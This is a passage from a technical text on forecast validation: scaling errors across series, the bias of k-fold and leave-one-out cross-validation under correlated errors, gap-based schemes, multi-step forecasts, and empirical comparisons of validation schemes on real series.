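| −0.9 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.995 | 1 |

If a poor λ raises the squared error by 10% on every series, each series' score rises by 10% of its scaled error. Dividing by the variance therefore gives persistent series little influence, and dividing by the naive error gives little influence to series that swing back and forth. Dividing by the residual variance gives every series equal influence.

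The residual variance depends on the penalty λ, so scaling each candidate's errors by its own residual variance makes a heavily penalised model look better because it fits badly. In the worked example with eight observations and S = 5, the MSFE was 8% higher at λ = 24 than at λ = 0. Dividing each MSFE by the same candidate's in-sample error from the full series reduces the gap to about 0.25%. Scaling every candidate's errors by the residual variance of one reference model, such as a short autoregression fitted to each series, avoids this problem.

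### Which observations should set the scale

A standard deviation computed on the full sample includes observations that come after the forecasts it scales. With a single series, this does not change how the candidates rank, because the divisor is the same for all of them. The same holds for several series if λ is tuned separately for each.

When the series share a λ, their standard deviations set the weight each series gets, so including later data in them can change which candidate wins. Suppose the forecaster in the two-series example keeps the last quarter of the sample as a test period, and series B jumps by 30 units at the start of that quarter and stays there. The jump adds 0.25 × 0.75 × 30² = 169 to B's variance, which raises its full-sample standard deviation from 2 to 13.1. A's standard deviation is still 200, so the ratio of A's to B's falls to 15.2, below the 16.5 at which the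 choice changes. Candidate 1 now wins, with a score of 0.137 against 0.138 for candidate 2.

The forecasts and errors in the tuning period haven't changed, but the forecaster chose a different λ because of a jump in the test period, so the test errors are no longer strictly out of sample. This can happen only when the candidates rank differently on different series and the relative scales of those series change over time. If one candidate is best on every series, no set of positive weights can change the choice.

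Computing each σᵢ on the first calibration window, observations 1 to S, avoids the problem because it fixes the weights before the first scored forecast. However, a short window gives a noisy scale. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, measured this in simulated monthly data with a 12-month season. For a seasonal ARIMA process, the coefficient of variation of the MASE divisor (its standard deviation relative to its mean) was 0.33 with 24 observations, which supply only 12 seasonal differences, and 0.09 with 200. More data does not always help, since for a seasonal exponential-smoothing process the coefficient stayed between 0.34 and 0.44 at every length.

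When errors are squared and the scale estimates have a coefficient of variation of 0.33, a series whose scale is estimated one standard deviation too low gets about four times the weight of one whose scale is estimated equally too high. At 0.09 the ratio is 1.4. Ebrahim and colleagues found that ratios between methods on the same series were much less affected. Noise in the scale estimates matters mainly when the forecaster averages over a few series, since with hundreds of them the errors in the weights largely cancel.

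Another option is to update the scale as the origin moves. Neubauer and Filzmoser divide each error in their tuning period by the root mean squared naive error up to that date, and for the test period they fix the scale at its value on the training data. The moving scale uses no data from after the error's date, but it gives origins different weights, even within one series. In the eight-observation example with S = 4, the mean squared change falls from 4.33 at origin 4 to 3.17 at origin 7, so the last error counts for more than before, and the lead of λ = 24 over λ = 0 grows from 2.4% to 3.7%.

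Neubauer and Filzmoser's scale also includes the change from the previous observation to the one being forecast, so a sudden jump increases the divisor for its own forecast error. This makes the score less sensitive to outliers, but it also reduces the penalty for failing to forecast a jump.

Scaling the data before fitting is riskier than scaling the errors afterwards, because a full-sample mean leaks later observations into the forecasts. The leak favours heavily penalised models, whose forecasts stay close to that mean. For independent observations with variance σ², the full-sample mean has an expected squared error of σ²(1 − 1/T) as a forecast of any one of them. A forecast that uses only the mean of the first t observations has an expected squared error of σ²(1 + 1/t) for a later observation. With t = 40 and T = 60, the leak makes the heavily penalised model look about 4% better than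 it is. Models with a small λ rely less on the mean when the series is persistent, so they benefit less. One fixed σᵢ may therefore be enough for scaling the errors, but not for scaling the data used in fitting.

The forecaster can also check the choice of scale without refitting any models, by storing the raw errors for every candidate, series and origin and rescoring them with a different divisor. If the standard deviation and the naive error from the first window lead to the same λ, the scaling hardly matters. If they lead to different values, comparing the candidates series by series will show which series cause the disagreement, and the forecaster can then decide how much weight those series deserve.

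## K-fold cross-validation on a smooth trend and on an autoregression

The models scored in the preceding sections were fitted only to earlier data. K-fold cross-validation also fits them to later data, which can distort the score and change the choice of λ. On the eight-observation series from the worked example, leave-one-out cross-validation gives a mean squared error of 1.994 at λ = 0 and 2.073 at λ = 24, so the forecaster keeps λ = 0, whereas a rolling origin starting at S = 4 led to λ = 24. Seven rows are too few to show which choice is better.

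### The cross-term in the score

Let y(i) = μ(i) + ε(i), where μ(i) is the part of the observation that the analyst wants to estimate and ε(i) is an error with mean zero and variance σ², uncorrelated with μ(i). Let μ̃(i) be the prediction of a model fitted without observation i. The prediction misses by ε(i) + μ(i) − μ̃(i), and the expected square of that sum is

E[(y(i) − μ̃(i))²] = σ² + E[(μ(i) − μ̃(i))²] − 2E[μ̃(i)ε(i)].

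The first term is noise, which is the same for every candidate. The second is the estimation error, which the analyst wants to minimise. The last, the cross-term, depends on whether the prediction is related to the error in the observation it predicts. When observations are independent, the cross-term is zero, so the candidate with the lowest expected score also has the lowest estimation error. Dependence between observations may leave information about ε(i) in the training data even though observation i is missing, and the cross-term can then change the ranking if it differs between candidates.

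### A smooth trend with positively correlated errors

Suppose an analyst wants to estimate a slow trend, and the errors around it follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.5, so errors k steps apart have a correlation of 0.5^k. The analyst estimates the trend at each date by averaging the m observations on each side, where m is the tuning parameter. If the trend is flat, a wider window is always better. The table gives the expected leave-one-out score in units of σ².

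| m | Estimation error | Cross-term | Score | Score if the errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.625 | −1.000 | 0.625 | 1.500 |
| 2 | 0.445 | −0.750 | 0.695 | 1.250 |
| 5 | 0.241 | −0.388 | 0.854 | 1.100 |
| 10 | 0.135 | −0.200 | 0.935 | 1.050 |
| 20 | 0.071 | −0.100 | 0.971 | 1.025 |

The estimation error falls as the window widens, but the score rises, so an analyst who minimises the score picks the window with the largest estimation error in the table. When the left-out observation lies above the trend, its neighbours usually do too. The average of its two nearest neighbours therefore reproduces part of its deviation from the trend, which lowers the score without bringing the estimate any closer to the trend. A wide window weakens this effect because most of its observations deviate from the trend almost independently of the left-out one.

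For wide windows the score is approximately σ²[1 + (1 − 2R)/(2m)], where R is the sum of the error autocorrelations at all positive lags. When R exceeds one half, the score ranks the windows in reverse order. For a first-order autoregression, this happens when the coefficient is above one third. The approximation is poor for narrow windows, and the narrowest one can score best at weaker correlations too. With a coefficient of 0.3, the score is 0.945 at m = 1 and 1.002 at m = 20. With a coefficient of 0.2, wider windows score better on a flat trend. On a curved trend, where a wide window also adds bias, the cross-term still shifts the choice towards too little smoothing.

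Hart (1991), in *Kernel Regression Estimation with Time Series Errors*, proved a similar result for kernel smoothers, which are moving averages that give nearby observations more weight. Because the nearest neighbours carry the most weight, even weaker correlation is enough to make cross-validation choose, in long series, a bandwidth (the half-width of the window) so small that the trend estimate passes almost through every data point. With the quartic kernel, a common choice, the threshold is a correlation of 0.155 between neighbouring errors if they follow a first-order autoregression, and 0.170 if only adjacent errors are correlated.

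In *Kernel Regression in the Presence of Correlated Errors* (2011), De Brabanter and colleagues measured the effect on 200 simulated observations with a smooth hump-shaped trend. Their corrected method leaves a gap around each left-out observation.

| Autocorrelation of the errors | Bandwidth from leave-one-out | Bandwidth from the corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.14 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
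| 0.37 | 0.0084 | 0.13 |
| 0.61 | 0.0072 | 0.13 |

The bandwidths are fractions of the series, so 0.0072 is less than one and a half observations. The best bandwidth instead gets larger when errors are positively correlated, because each observation then contains less information and more averaging is needed.

The damage to the estimate can be large. In a companion paper, *Kernel Regression with Correlated Errors*, De Brabanter and colleagues smoothed series of 400 observations. With independent errors, the squared error of the estimated trend averaged 0.009 for both leave-one-out and the corrected method. With an autoregressive coefficient of 0.5, it averaged 0.33 for leave-one-out and 0.033 for the corrected method. They report the same problem for k-fold cross-validation. Random folds leave most of an observation's neighbours in the training data, so the cross-term remains. Negative correlation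 did little harm in these simulations, although in principle it reverses the sign of the cross-term and leads to too much smoothing.

Information criteria that assume uncorrelated errors fail in the same way. Hart tested one on 100 simulated series of 300 observations, with an error correlation of 0.7 and fairly large noise. The best bandwidth averaged about 42 observations on each side, but the criterion gave about 2.5 on every series. On an index of European wheat prices from 1500 to 1869, the same criterion gave a bandwidth of 2.1 years, while versions that allowed for correlation gave 24 and 37 years. Opsomer, Wang and Yang (2001), in *Nonparametric Regression with Correlated Errors*, review similar failures for kernel regression, smoothing splines and wavelets.

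Hart also explains that the cross-validation score measures how well a method predicts a missing observation from the rest of the series. When the errors follow a first-order autoregression with correlation ρ, the best such prediction is the trend plus ρ/(1 + ρ²) times the sum of the two neighbouring errors. For ρ = 0.5, that is 0.4 times each neighbour's error. A narrow window approximates this prediction, so it works well for filling in a missing value. Estimating the trend and forecasting are different tasks, and in forecasting the later neighbour has not been observed yet.

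### Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo on autoregressions

In the trend example, the correlation between neighbouring observations was part of the error. An autoregression instead regresses each observation on the previous one, so the lag accounts for that correlation and the remaining errors are uncorrelated. The rows of the regression table still overlap, since y(5) is the target in one row and a predictor in the next.

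Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series prediction*, argue that this overlap does not invalidate k-fold cross-validation. For a purely autoregressive model, the analyst can assign rows to folds at random, as with independent data, provided the model's errors are uncorrelated. The errors are uncorrelated when the candidate contains a more appropriate model as a special case, for example when it has five lags and the series needs three. K-fold cross-validation is therefore valid for an overfitted autoregression, which suits machine-learning forecasters, who usually start with a flexible model and use cross-validation to constrain it. Ahrens and colleagues draw the same conclusion for penalised regressions.

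The condition that the errors are uncorrelated is essential. In an earlier working paper, *A Note on the Validity of Cross-Validation for Evaluating Time Series Prediction* (2015), Bergmeir and colleagues claimed more generally that the usual machine-learning setup makes k-fold cross-validation possible. The abstract of that paper did not mention the condition, but the 2018 abstract does.

To test the argument, they ran 1,000 trials with series of 200 observations from three processes. K-fold cross-validation compared favourably with out-of-sample evaluation, which scores the model only on the end of the series, and with "non-dependent" cross-validation, which removes every training row that shares a value with a test row.

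The likely reason is the number of rows each method can use. An autoregression with five lags has 195 rows. K-fold cross-validation scores all 195, while holding out the last fifth scores 39. With normally distributed errors, the standard error of the average squared error is about 10% with 195 rows and 23% with 39. Non-dependent cross-validation instead loses most of its training data. With five random folds, a row stays in the training data only if it and all neighbours within five rows on either side avoid the test fold. On average, fewer than 20 of the 195 rows remain to estimate five coefficients.

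K-fold cross-validation also requires a model that can be fitted with some rows missing. Bergmeir, in the survey *Forecasting* (2020), notes that many forecasting techniques process the series one observation at a time and have difficulty with gaps. Exponential smoothing is an example. A regression on lagged values avoids this problem, because deleting a row leaves the others unchanged.

### Autoregressions with too few lags

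If the model leaves out an important lag, its errors are correlated and the cross-term is no longer zero. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) gives this as a case where standard cross-validation fails.

A forecaster has 200 observations of a monthly series with mean zero, in which each value is 0.7 times the value twelve months earlier plus independent noise. Lags 1 to 5 are useless for forecasting this series. The forecaster compares an autoregression on those lags with a forecast of zero every month. The figures below are first-order approximations, in units of the series' variance.

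| | Forecast of zero | Five useless lags |
|---|---|---|
| Expected leave-one-out score | 1.000 | 0.976 |
| Expected squared error of the next forecast | 1.000 | 1.026 |

The forecaster would choose the five lags, although they make the forecasts worse. Each left-out row has lags and a target similar to those of the rows twelve months earlier and twelve months later. By chance, high values in May may have followed high values in March throughout the sample. The regression fits that pattern in the other years and then appears to predict the left-out May. The estimation error is 0.075, but the cross-term of −0.099 more than offsets it. Half of the cross-term comes from later years, which are not available for a real forecast.

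The R function CVar, which implements the method of Bergmeir and colleagues, checks for this with a Ljung-Box test, which tests the residuals for autocorrelation at many lags at once. Caceres and Hyndman, in the documentation *CVar {forecast}*, warn that a significant result means the model underfits the data and that the cross-validated errors may then be too low. The test covers 24 lags by default, including lag 12. It has limited power in short series, so a nonsignificant result does not prove that the errors are uncorrelated.

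### Lusompa's counterexample

A recent objection applies even when the model is correct. In *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Lusompa (2025) shows that the cross-term is generally not zero in finite samples with martingale-difference errors. These errors have an expected value of zero given everything that happened before them, and statisticians have widely held since the early 1990s that cross-validation is unbiased with them.

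The counterexample is a stationary first-order autoregression, y(i) = φy(i−1) + ε(i), with the correct model as the candidate. The model predicts the left-out observation y(i) as y(i−1) times a slope estimated from the other rows. None of those rows has y(i) as its target, but the next row has y(i) as its predictor, and y(i) contains ε(i). All later values also contain ε(i), with weights that fade as powers of φ. The estimated slope therefore depends on the left-out error. The martingale property rules out predicting an error from the past, but an error can still be related to later observations.

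A small numerical example shows the cross-term. Let y(0) = 1 and φ = 0.5, and let the errors be independent, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The series gives three rows, (y(0), y(1)), (y(1), y(2)) and (y(2), y(3)). The analyst leaves out the middle row and estimates the slope from the other two. Averaging over the two possible values of ε(3) gives these results.

| ε(1) | ε(2) | y(1) | y(2) | Estimated slope | Prediction of y(2) | Prediction × ε(2) |
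|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.746 | 1.119 | 1.119 |
| +1 | −1 | 1.50 | −0.25 | 1.441 | 2.162 | −2.162 |
| −1 | +1 | −0.50 | 0.75 | −0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.50 | −1.25 | 0.110 | −0.055 | 0.055 |

The last column averages −0.229, so the cross-term for this row is +0.459. The left-out error affects the slope by changing the weight of the third row. When ε(2) = +1 and y(1) = 1.5, the third row has a large predictor, 1.75, and pulls the slope towards its true value. When ε(2) = −1, the predictor is only −0.25, so the slope is determined almost entirely by the first row and is near 1.5.

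The average product is −0.007 for the first row. It is exactly zero for the last row because nothing in the training data comes after ε(3). Lusompa notes that this also holds for the last observation in the general case.

The cross-term depends on both the candidate model and the process, so it can change which model has the lowest score. It would disappear if the errors had mean zero given all past and future predictors, a condition called strict exogeneity. Lagged values of the series being forecast violate this condition because each error is part of a value that later becomes a predictor.

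Lusompa traces the disagreement with Bergmeir and colleagues to an early step in their proof, where they assume that the expected score is approximately noise plus estimation error, which leaves out the cross-term. They then study how the errors affect the variance of the estimate. Lusompa does not report how large the cross-term is, and acknowledges that it vanishes as the sample grows, because the estimated slope converges to a constant, which cannot be correlated with an error.

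The algebra suggests that the bias vanishes quickly. The slope's estimation error is the sum of y(j−1)ε(j) over the training rows, divided by the sum of y(j−1)². If the denominator were fixed, the cross-term would be a sum of expected values of y(i−1)ε(i)y(j−1)ε(j). Each is zero, because whichever of the two errors comes later has mean zero given everything else in the product. Only the randomness of the denominator produces a bias, and under standard conditions this bias shrinks like 1/T², while the estimation error shrinks like 1/T. With a few lags and 200 observations, the approximation of Bergmeir and colleagues should therefore be good, which fits their simulations. The argument gives no such assurance for a vector autoregression with 80 coefficients per equation and 76 rows, because the denominator is then a large and very noisy matrix.

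### Why rolling-origin errors have no cross-term

The exemption for the last observation extends to every one-step-ahead error from a rolling origin. At origin t, observation t+1 is like the last one in the series, because the training data include nothing later. Let μ(t+1) be the expected value of y(t+1) given all observations up to t. The error ε(t+1) = y(t+1) − μ(t+1) has mean zero given those observations. The forecast depends only on the same observations, so its product with ε(t+1) also has mean zero.

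This holds exactly in samples of any size. It also holds when the candidate model is wrong, since the argument depends only on the dates of the data used in the forecast. In the worked example, the last leave-one-out errors are the same as those at origin 7, while all the other leave-one-out errors use later data.

With a trend and correlated errors, μ(t+1) includes the part of the next error that the past predicts. The score therefore measures forecast accuracy, not how well the smoother estimates the trend. If the analyst in the trend example forecasts the next observation with the average of the last m, the expected squared error is 1.00 for m = 1, 1.06 for m = 5 and 1.04 for m = 20. These are the true errors of the forecasts, but they do not show which m estimates the trend best. To estimate the trend, the analyst needs one of the corrected methods.

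Rolling-origin cross-validation trains on less data and scores fewer errors than K-fold. The table compares the schemes for a correctly specified autoregression with five lags and 200 observations. The model has an estimation error of 2.6% of σ² when fitted to all 195 rows.

| Scheme | Rows in each fit | Errors scored | Average estimation error | Standard error of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
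| Leave-one-out | 194 | 195 | 2.6% | 10% |
| Five random folds | 156 | 195 | 3.2% | 10% |
| Rolling origin, S = 67 | 62 to 194 | 133 | 4.3% | 12% |
| Rolling origin, S = 100 | 95 to 194 | 100 | 3.6% | 14% |

As in order selection, the rolling schemes overstate the estimation error of the final model. Their scores are also noisier, so they distinguish similar candidates less reliably, even though the noise shared by all candidates cancels in a comparison. For a short, stationary series and an autoregression with enough lags, k-fold cross-validation may well lead to a better choice. When the analyst is unsure that the model has enough lags, the rolling origin is safer because its validity does not depend on them.

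### Leaving a gap around the held-out data

Another way to reduce the cross-term is to delete the observations most closely related to the left-out one. In h-block cross-validation, which Burman, Chow and Nolan proposed in 1994, the training data exclude the left-out observation and the h observations on each side of it. Lusompa suggests this method, or a similar one by Chu and Marron, to anyone concerned about finite-sample bias.

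In the trend example with a correlation of 0.5, if the analyst drops three observations and averages the next m on each side, the expected score falls steadily from 1.38 at m = 1 to 1.06 at m = 20, so the widest window correctly scores best.

The gap removes only part of the correlation. De Brabanter and colleagues show that, for a kernel smoother, the cross-term is proportional to the sum of the error autocovariances from lag 1 onwards, and a gap of l observations on each side removes the first l of them. If the errors follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient ρ, a fraction ρ^l of the cross-term remains. With ρ = 0.5, a gap of three observations leaves 12.5% of it. With ρ = 0.9, the gap must be at least 22 observations to bring it below 10%.

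The analyst therefore needs an estimate of the correlation to choose the gap, and a good estimate of the correlation requires a good estimate of the trend. De Brabanter and colleagues avoid this circularity with a kernel that gives zero weight to the point being estimated and little weight to its immediate neighbours. This kernel removes most of the cross-term without any knowledge of the correlation, but it estimates the trend less accurately than an ordinary kernel, so they use it only for a preliminary fit. They set the gap at the first lag where the autocorrelation of that fit's residuals is insignificant, then choose the final bandwidth using an ordinary kernel with that gap.

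Gaps remove far fewer training rows when the test rows form contiguous blocks than when they are chosen at random. For the five-lag autoregression with 195 rows, random folds with five rows dropped around each test row left fewer than 20 rows for training. Cutting the series into five consecutive blocks of 39 rows and dropping five rows on each side of the test block leaves 146 training rows when the test block is in the middle. Even without gaps, most test rows in a contiguous block have no training rows next to them. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* (2021) notes that Bergmeir and a co-author recommend this blocked form for stationary series.

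Racine's hv-block cross-validation (2000) combines the two ideas by holding out a block of 2v + 1 observations and dropping h more on each side. With 200 observations, v = 20 and h = 5, each fit uses 149. The gap reduces the dependence between training and test data, and the larger test block is meant to make model selection consistent. Leave-one-out, like AIC, can keep unneeded lags however long the series is. Fitting on a smaller share of the data counters this by penalising extra coefficients more heavily, as a short sliding window does.

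A gap cannot make up for a missing lag without discarding too many rows. In the seasonal example, dropping twelve months on each side removes only about half of the cross-term, because the rows 24 and 36 months away are still related to the left-out one. Adding the twelfth lag to the model removes the correlation in the errors.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

Leave-one-out cross-validation has a further problem with direct forecasts h steps ahead. Even with the correct model, the errors are correlated. For a first-order autoregression with coefficient α and shocks u, the error of a four-step forecast is

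u(t) + αu(t−1) + α²u(t−2) + α³u(t−3).

Errors for neighbouring dates overlap, so the rows next to the left-out one contain much of its error.

Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, works out what this does to the score. For one-step forecasts with constant error variance, in-sample fit understates the expected squared forecast error by 2kσ²/n, where k is the number of coefficients and n the number of rows. AIC and leave-one-out both correct for this amount. For h-step forecasts, the correct amount is 2Bσ²/n, where B depends on how persistent the predictors and errors are. In a simple case with independent predictors that each have autocorrelation ρ, and errors that are sums of h equally weighted shocks,

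B = k[1 + 2 Σⱼ ρʲ(1 − j/h)],

where j runs from 1 to h − 1. The table gives B/k, the factor by which leave-one-out underpenalises each coefficient.

| Horizon h | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ close to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 12 | 2.7 | 8.2 | 12 |

With four predictors, 200 rows, ρ = 0.9 and a twelve-month horizon, leave-one-out corrects for 4% of σ² when it should correct for 33%. The forecaster will therefore tend to choose models with too many predictors or penalties that are too small, and the problem gets worse as the horizon grows.

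Hansen's remedy is leave-h-out cross-validation, which leaves out observation t and the h − 1 observations on each side of it, or 23 observations when h = 12. Hansen shows that the resulting score is approximately unbiased for the expected squared forecast error, although the paper is a preliminary draft and its proofs are sketches. In simulations with 50 observations from a first-order autoregression, Hansen used the leave-one-out and leave-h-out scores to choose between two models and to set weights for averaging them. Averaging with leave-h-out weights gave the most accurate forecasts in nearly every case. Its advantage over the leave-one-out versions was large at eight and twelve steps when the series was persistent, and smaller at four steps.

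Hansen points out that this may not contradict the theory in which AIC is efficient for infinite-order autoregressions. That theory concerns comparisons between long models that differ by one lag with a tiny coefficient, where the usual penalty is about right.

A rolling origin provides the required gap if the forecaster builds the regression table correctly. At origin t, the latest training target is y(t), and the error in forecasting y(t+h) contains only shocks from after t. Each row of the table pairs predictors from one date with a target h periods later, so the last usable row has predictors from date t − h. If a program instead keeps every row with predictors dated up to t − 1, the training data include targets as late as y(t+h−1). Those targets share shocks with the forecast error, so the cross-term is no longer zero.

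## How the validation schemes compare on real series

The case for and against k-fold cross-validation has so far rested on algebra and simulated series, where the researcher knows the process that generated the data. Real series also shift in level, contain outliers and stop following old patterns. Vitor Cerqueira and co-authors compared the schemes on collections of real series to see how much this matters. They studied both which scheme best estimates a model's future error and which one leads the forecaster to the best model.

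### Estimating an error and choosing a model

Suppose a forecaster uses two validation schemes to score three models whose true errors on future data will be 1.00, 1.02 and 1.10.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average miss | Model chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True error | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.10 | | |
| Scheme A | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.20 | Model 1 |
| Scheme B | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 0.02 | Model 2 |

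Scheme A leads to the right choice of model even though it understates every error by 0.20, whereas Scheme B's error estimates are ten times as accurate but lead to the wrong choice. Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares use a similar example in *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting* to explain why researchers need to test separately how well a scheme estimates error and how well it chooses a model.

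A model's validation score can be written as L + b + u, where L is its true error, b is a bias shared by all the candidates, and u is the remaining error in the score, which is specific to that model. Both b and u affect how accurately the score estimates L, but b doesn't affect which model scores best. An unusually volatile test period mostly raises b. When the candidates are similar, the cross-term in k-fold cross-validation is also mostly part of b, and it distorts the choice only to the extent that it differs between them.

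### Eleven schemes on 62 and 174 series

In *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019) compared 11 ways of estimating the one-step root mean squared error of a rule-based regression on lagged values. They used 62 half-hourly, hourly and daily series, such as water consumption in Porto, river flows and stock prices. They computed each estimate from the first 70% of a series, then fitted the regression to that whole 70% and measured its error on the remaining 30%. They ranked the schemes by how close their estimates came to the measured error.

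Four of the schemes used k-fold cross-validation with ten folds: random (shuffled) folds, folds made of consecutive blocks, and a version of each with a gap around the test data. The single holdout had a fixed origin, with the first 70% of the available data used for fitting and the remaining 30% for testing. The repeated holdout used ten random origins, fitting the model on the 60% of the data before each and testing it on the next 10%. The other five had a rolling origin. Two of these moved one observation at a time, with an expanding or a sliding window, and three moved a tenth of the data at a time.

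Repeated holdout had the best average rank over the 62 series, followed by the single holdout. The k-fold schemes tended to understate the error, and the others tended to overstate it. Shuffled k-fold was the most accurate scheme on the 31 series that passed a test of stationarity, but one of the worst on the other 31.

In the journal version of *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2020) repeated the experiment on 174 series with at least 500 observations each. The results were much the same for non-stationary series but changed for stationary ones.

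| | 62 series (2019) | 174 series (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Best on stationary series | shuffled k-fold | k-fold with consecutive blocks |
| Shuffled k-fold on stationary series | best | among the worst |
| Best on non-stationary series | repeated and single holdout | repeated holdout |
| Shuffled k-fold on non-stationary series | among the worst | worst |

The 2020 result for stationary series is more reliable than the earlier one. Of the 31 stationary series in the earlier study, nine were aerospace stock prices over the same four years and five were energy loads from one hospital, so the study had far fewer than 31 independent tests. The 2020 study had 97 stationary series from a wider range of sources. Consecutive blocks are also preferable to random folds on theoretical grounds.

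K-fold cross-validation underestimates forecast error on non-stationary series because its training data include observations from after the test fold. If a series shifts to a new level in its last year, most folds let the model learn the new level before it predicts that year. In real use, the forecaster has no data from the new level before a shift happens.

The basic procedure, one-step-ahead scoring with an expanding window, did not do especially well. In the 2020 study it ranked behind the version that moves a tenth of the data at a time, the best of the five rolling schemes. It also tended to understate the error, as did the one-step sliding window and the two shuffled forms of k-fold.

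The design of the experiment explains at least part of this. The researchers measured the true error with a model they fitted once and left unchanged for the last 30% of the series. One-step scoring refits the model after every observation, so it estimates the usually lower error of a model that is always up to date. The single holdout uses the same 70:30 split as the final test, on less data, and also doesn't refit, which may be why it came second in 2019 despite having only one origin. For a forecaster who refits every day or month, the true error would be different, and the one-step scheme would probably rank higher.

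Repeated holdout is close to a rolling-origin scheme. It trains on a fixed-length window, always tests on later data, and its origins all fall between 60% and 90% of the way through the available data. It differs from the block schemes mainly in where it starts, because every fit uses 60% of the data, while the first fit in the block schemes uses only 10%.

Cerqueira and colleagues cut 90 of the longer series to 1,000 observations and applied the schemes to between 100 and 900 of those observations. The schemes ranked about the same at every length, although k-fold's more efficient use of data should help most when data are scarce.

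### Choosing among 50 models

The second question is how often a scheme picks the best model, and how much accuracy the forecaster loses when it does not. In *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*, Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares tested this on 3,111 series, made up of the 174 from the earlier work and 2,937 daily series from the M4 competition. For each series, a scheme used the first 70% of the data to choose among 50 autoregressive models, including random forests, neural networks and penalised linear regressions. The best model was the one that forecast the last 30% most accurately.

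The comparison on real series covered ten schemes. It dropped the two rolling schemes that move one observation at a time and added a version of the expanding-block scheme that ignores the errors from the earliest blocks.

Each scheme picked the best of the 50 models on only 7% to 10% of the series, compared with 2% for a random pick. However, the chosen model was usually almost as accurate as the best one. The table gives the median percentage by which the chosen model's root mean squared error exceeded the best model's.

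| Scheme | All 3,111 series | 371 series under 1,000 observations | 2,740 longer series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding blocks | 0.28 | 1.39 | 0.24 |
| K-fold, consecutive blocks | 0.29 | 1.34 | 0.25 |
| K-fold, shuffled | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.29 |
| Sliding blocks | 0.34 | 1.70 | 0.28 |
| Expanding blocks, early errors ignored | 0.35 | 1.39 | 0.30 |
| Repeated holdout | 0.35 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| Single holdout | 0.58 | 2.25 | 0.51 |

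The hit rate was low and the loss was small because many of the 50 models were nearly identical. Five, for example, were linear regressions that differed only in how they mixed the ridge and lasso penalties. When several models are almost equally good, a little noise determines which one wins, and it hardly matters which does. The same is true when tuning λ over a fine grid.

Shuffled k-fold was the worst estimator of future error on the non-stationary series, yet its median loss in choosing a model was only 0.04 percentage points above that of the best scheme. Training on later data makes every candidate look better than it is, apparently by similar amounts. A forecaster who used shuffled folds to choose λ therefore probably lost little accuracy, but the winning λ's score is still a poor estimate of its future error.

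The single holdout did worst because it depends on one test period. For series under 1,000 observations, its median loss was 2.25%, compared with 1.30% to 1.70% for the other schemes in the table. The large differences are between one origin and several, and between short and long series. Differences among the schemes with several test periods are small compared with the variation between series. The interquartile range of the loss was about 0.7 percentage points across all series, and every scheme led to a large loss on some of them.

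The table also gives some evidence on how long the first calibration window should be. The expanding-block scheme starts scoring after a tenth of the data, and the trimmed version after about four tenths. The early start was slightly better on the longer series (0.24% against 0.30%) and no different on the shorter ones. Order-selection theory favours starting between a third and halfway through the sample when the coefficients are constant. These results do not clearly support that advice, but they do not contradict it either, because the differences are small and the candidates differ in much more than their number of lags.

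Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares also ranked the models within each block and averaged the ranks instead of the errors, so that one block with huge errors could not decide the outcome. With ranks, ignoring the early blocks did help on the shorter series, with a median loss of 1.30% against 1.44%. Overall, averaging ranks and averaging errors gave similar results.

### Validation across series

All the schemes so far split one series at a time. With a global model, like those in Zanotti's study, the forecaster can instead fit the model on some of the series and test it on others. Cerqueira, Oliveira and Roque (2026), in *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting*, compared six versions of this with the usual approach, which fits on all the series and tests on the last stretch of each.

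Both approaches fit the model only to the earlier part of the training series and measure its errors on the final observations of the test series. They differ in whether the test series were also used for training. The six versions divide the series in different ways, such as a single random 70:30 split, five folds, or five random draws with half of the series for fitting and a fifth for testing.

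The experiment used 5,776 series from 11 collections, covering tourism, electricity use, road traffic, hospital records and other subjects. Each procedure chose among ten neural network architectures. To imitate a business that keeps adding products or shops, the researchers hid a random 30% of the series in each collection until the final test, which covered the last observations of every series. They then repeated the experiment with no series hidden.

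The table summarises both experiments. Final accuracy is the chosen network's MASE, which measures its absolute error relative to that of a naive forecast.

| | Validation across time | Validation across series (six versions) |
|---|---|---|
| **New series in the final test** | | |
| Average miss of the error estimate | 0.109 | 0.120 to 0.141 |
| Share of estimates that were too low | 32% | 26% to 37% |
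| Share of cases in which the best network won | 27% | 15% to 36% |
| Mean final MASE | 0.883 | 0.857 to 0.877 |
| **No new series** | | |
| Average miss of the error estimate | 0.092 | 0.105 to 0.127 |
| Mean final MASE | 0.849 | 0.859 to 0.871 |

(The lower range for the average miss leaves out one version, which averaged 14.3, presumably because a network failed badly in a few runs.)

Validation across time gave the best error estimates in both experiments because it most closely resembles the final test. Like the final model, its models train on all the available series, and most or all of the series in the final test also appear in training. Validation across series trains on only half to four fifths of the series, so its models are usually somewhat less accurate than the final one, and its error estimates are too high more often than too low.

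Cerqueira and colleagues attribute the result for final accuracy to the kind of learning each approach favors. A network can learn patterns specific to particular series, which help it forecast those series but not others. When the validation series are also training series, this lowers the validation error. When they are different, only patterns that carry over to other series help. Validating on different series suits a forecaster who will meet new series, and validating on the training series suits one who will not.

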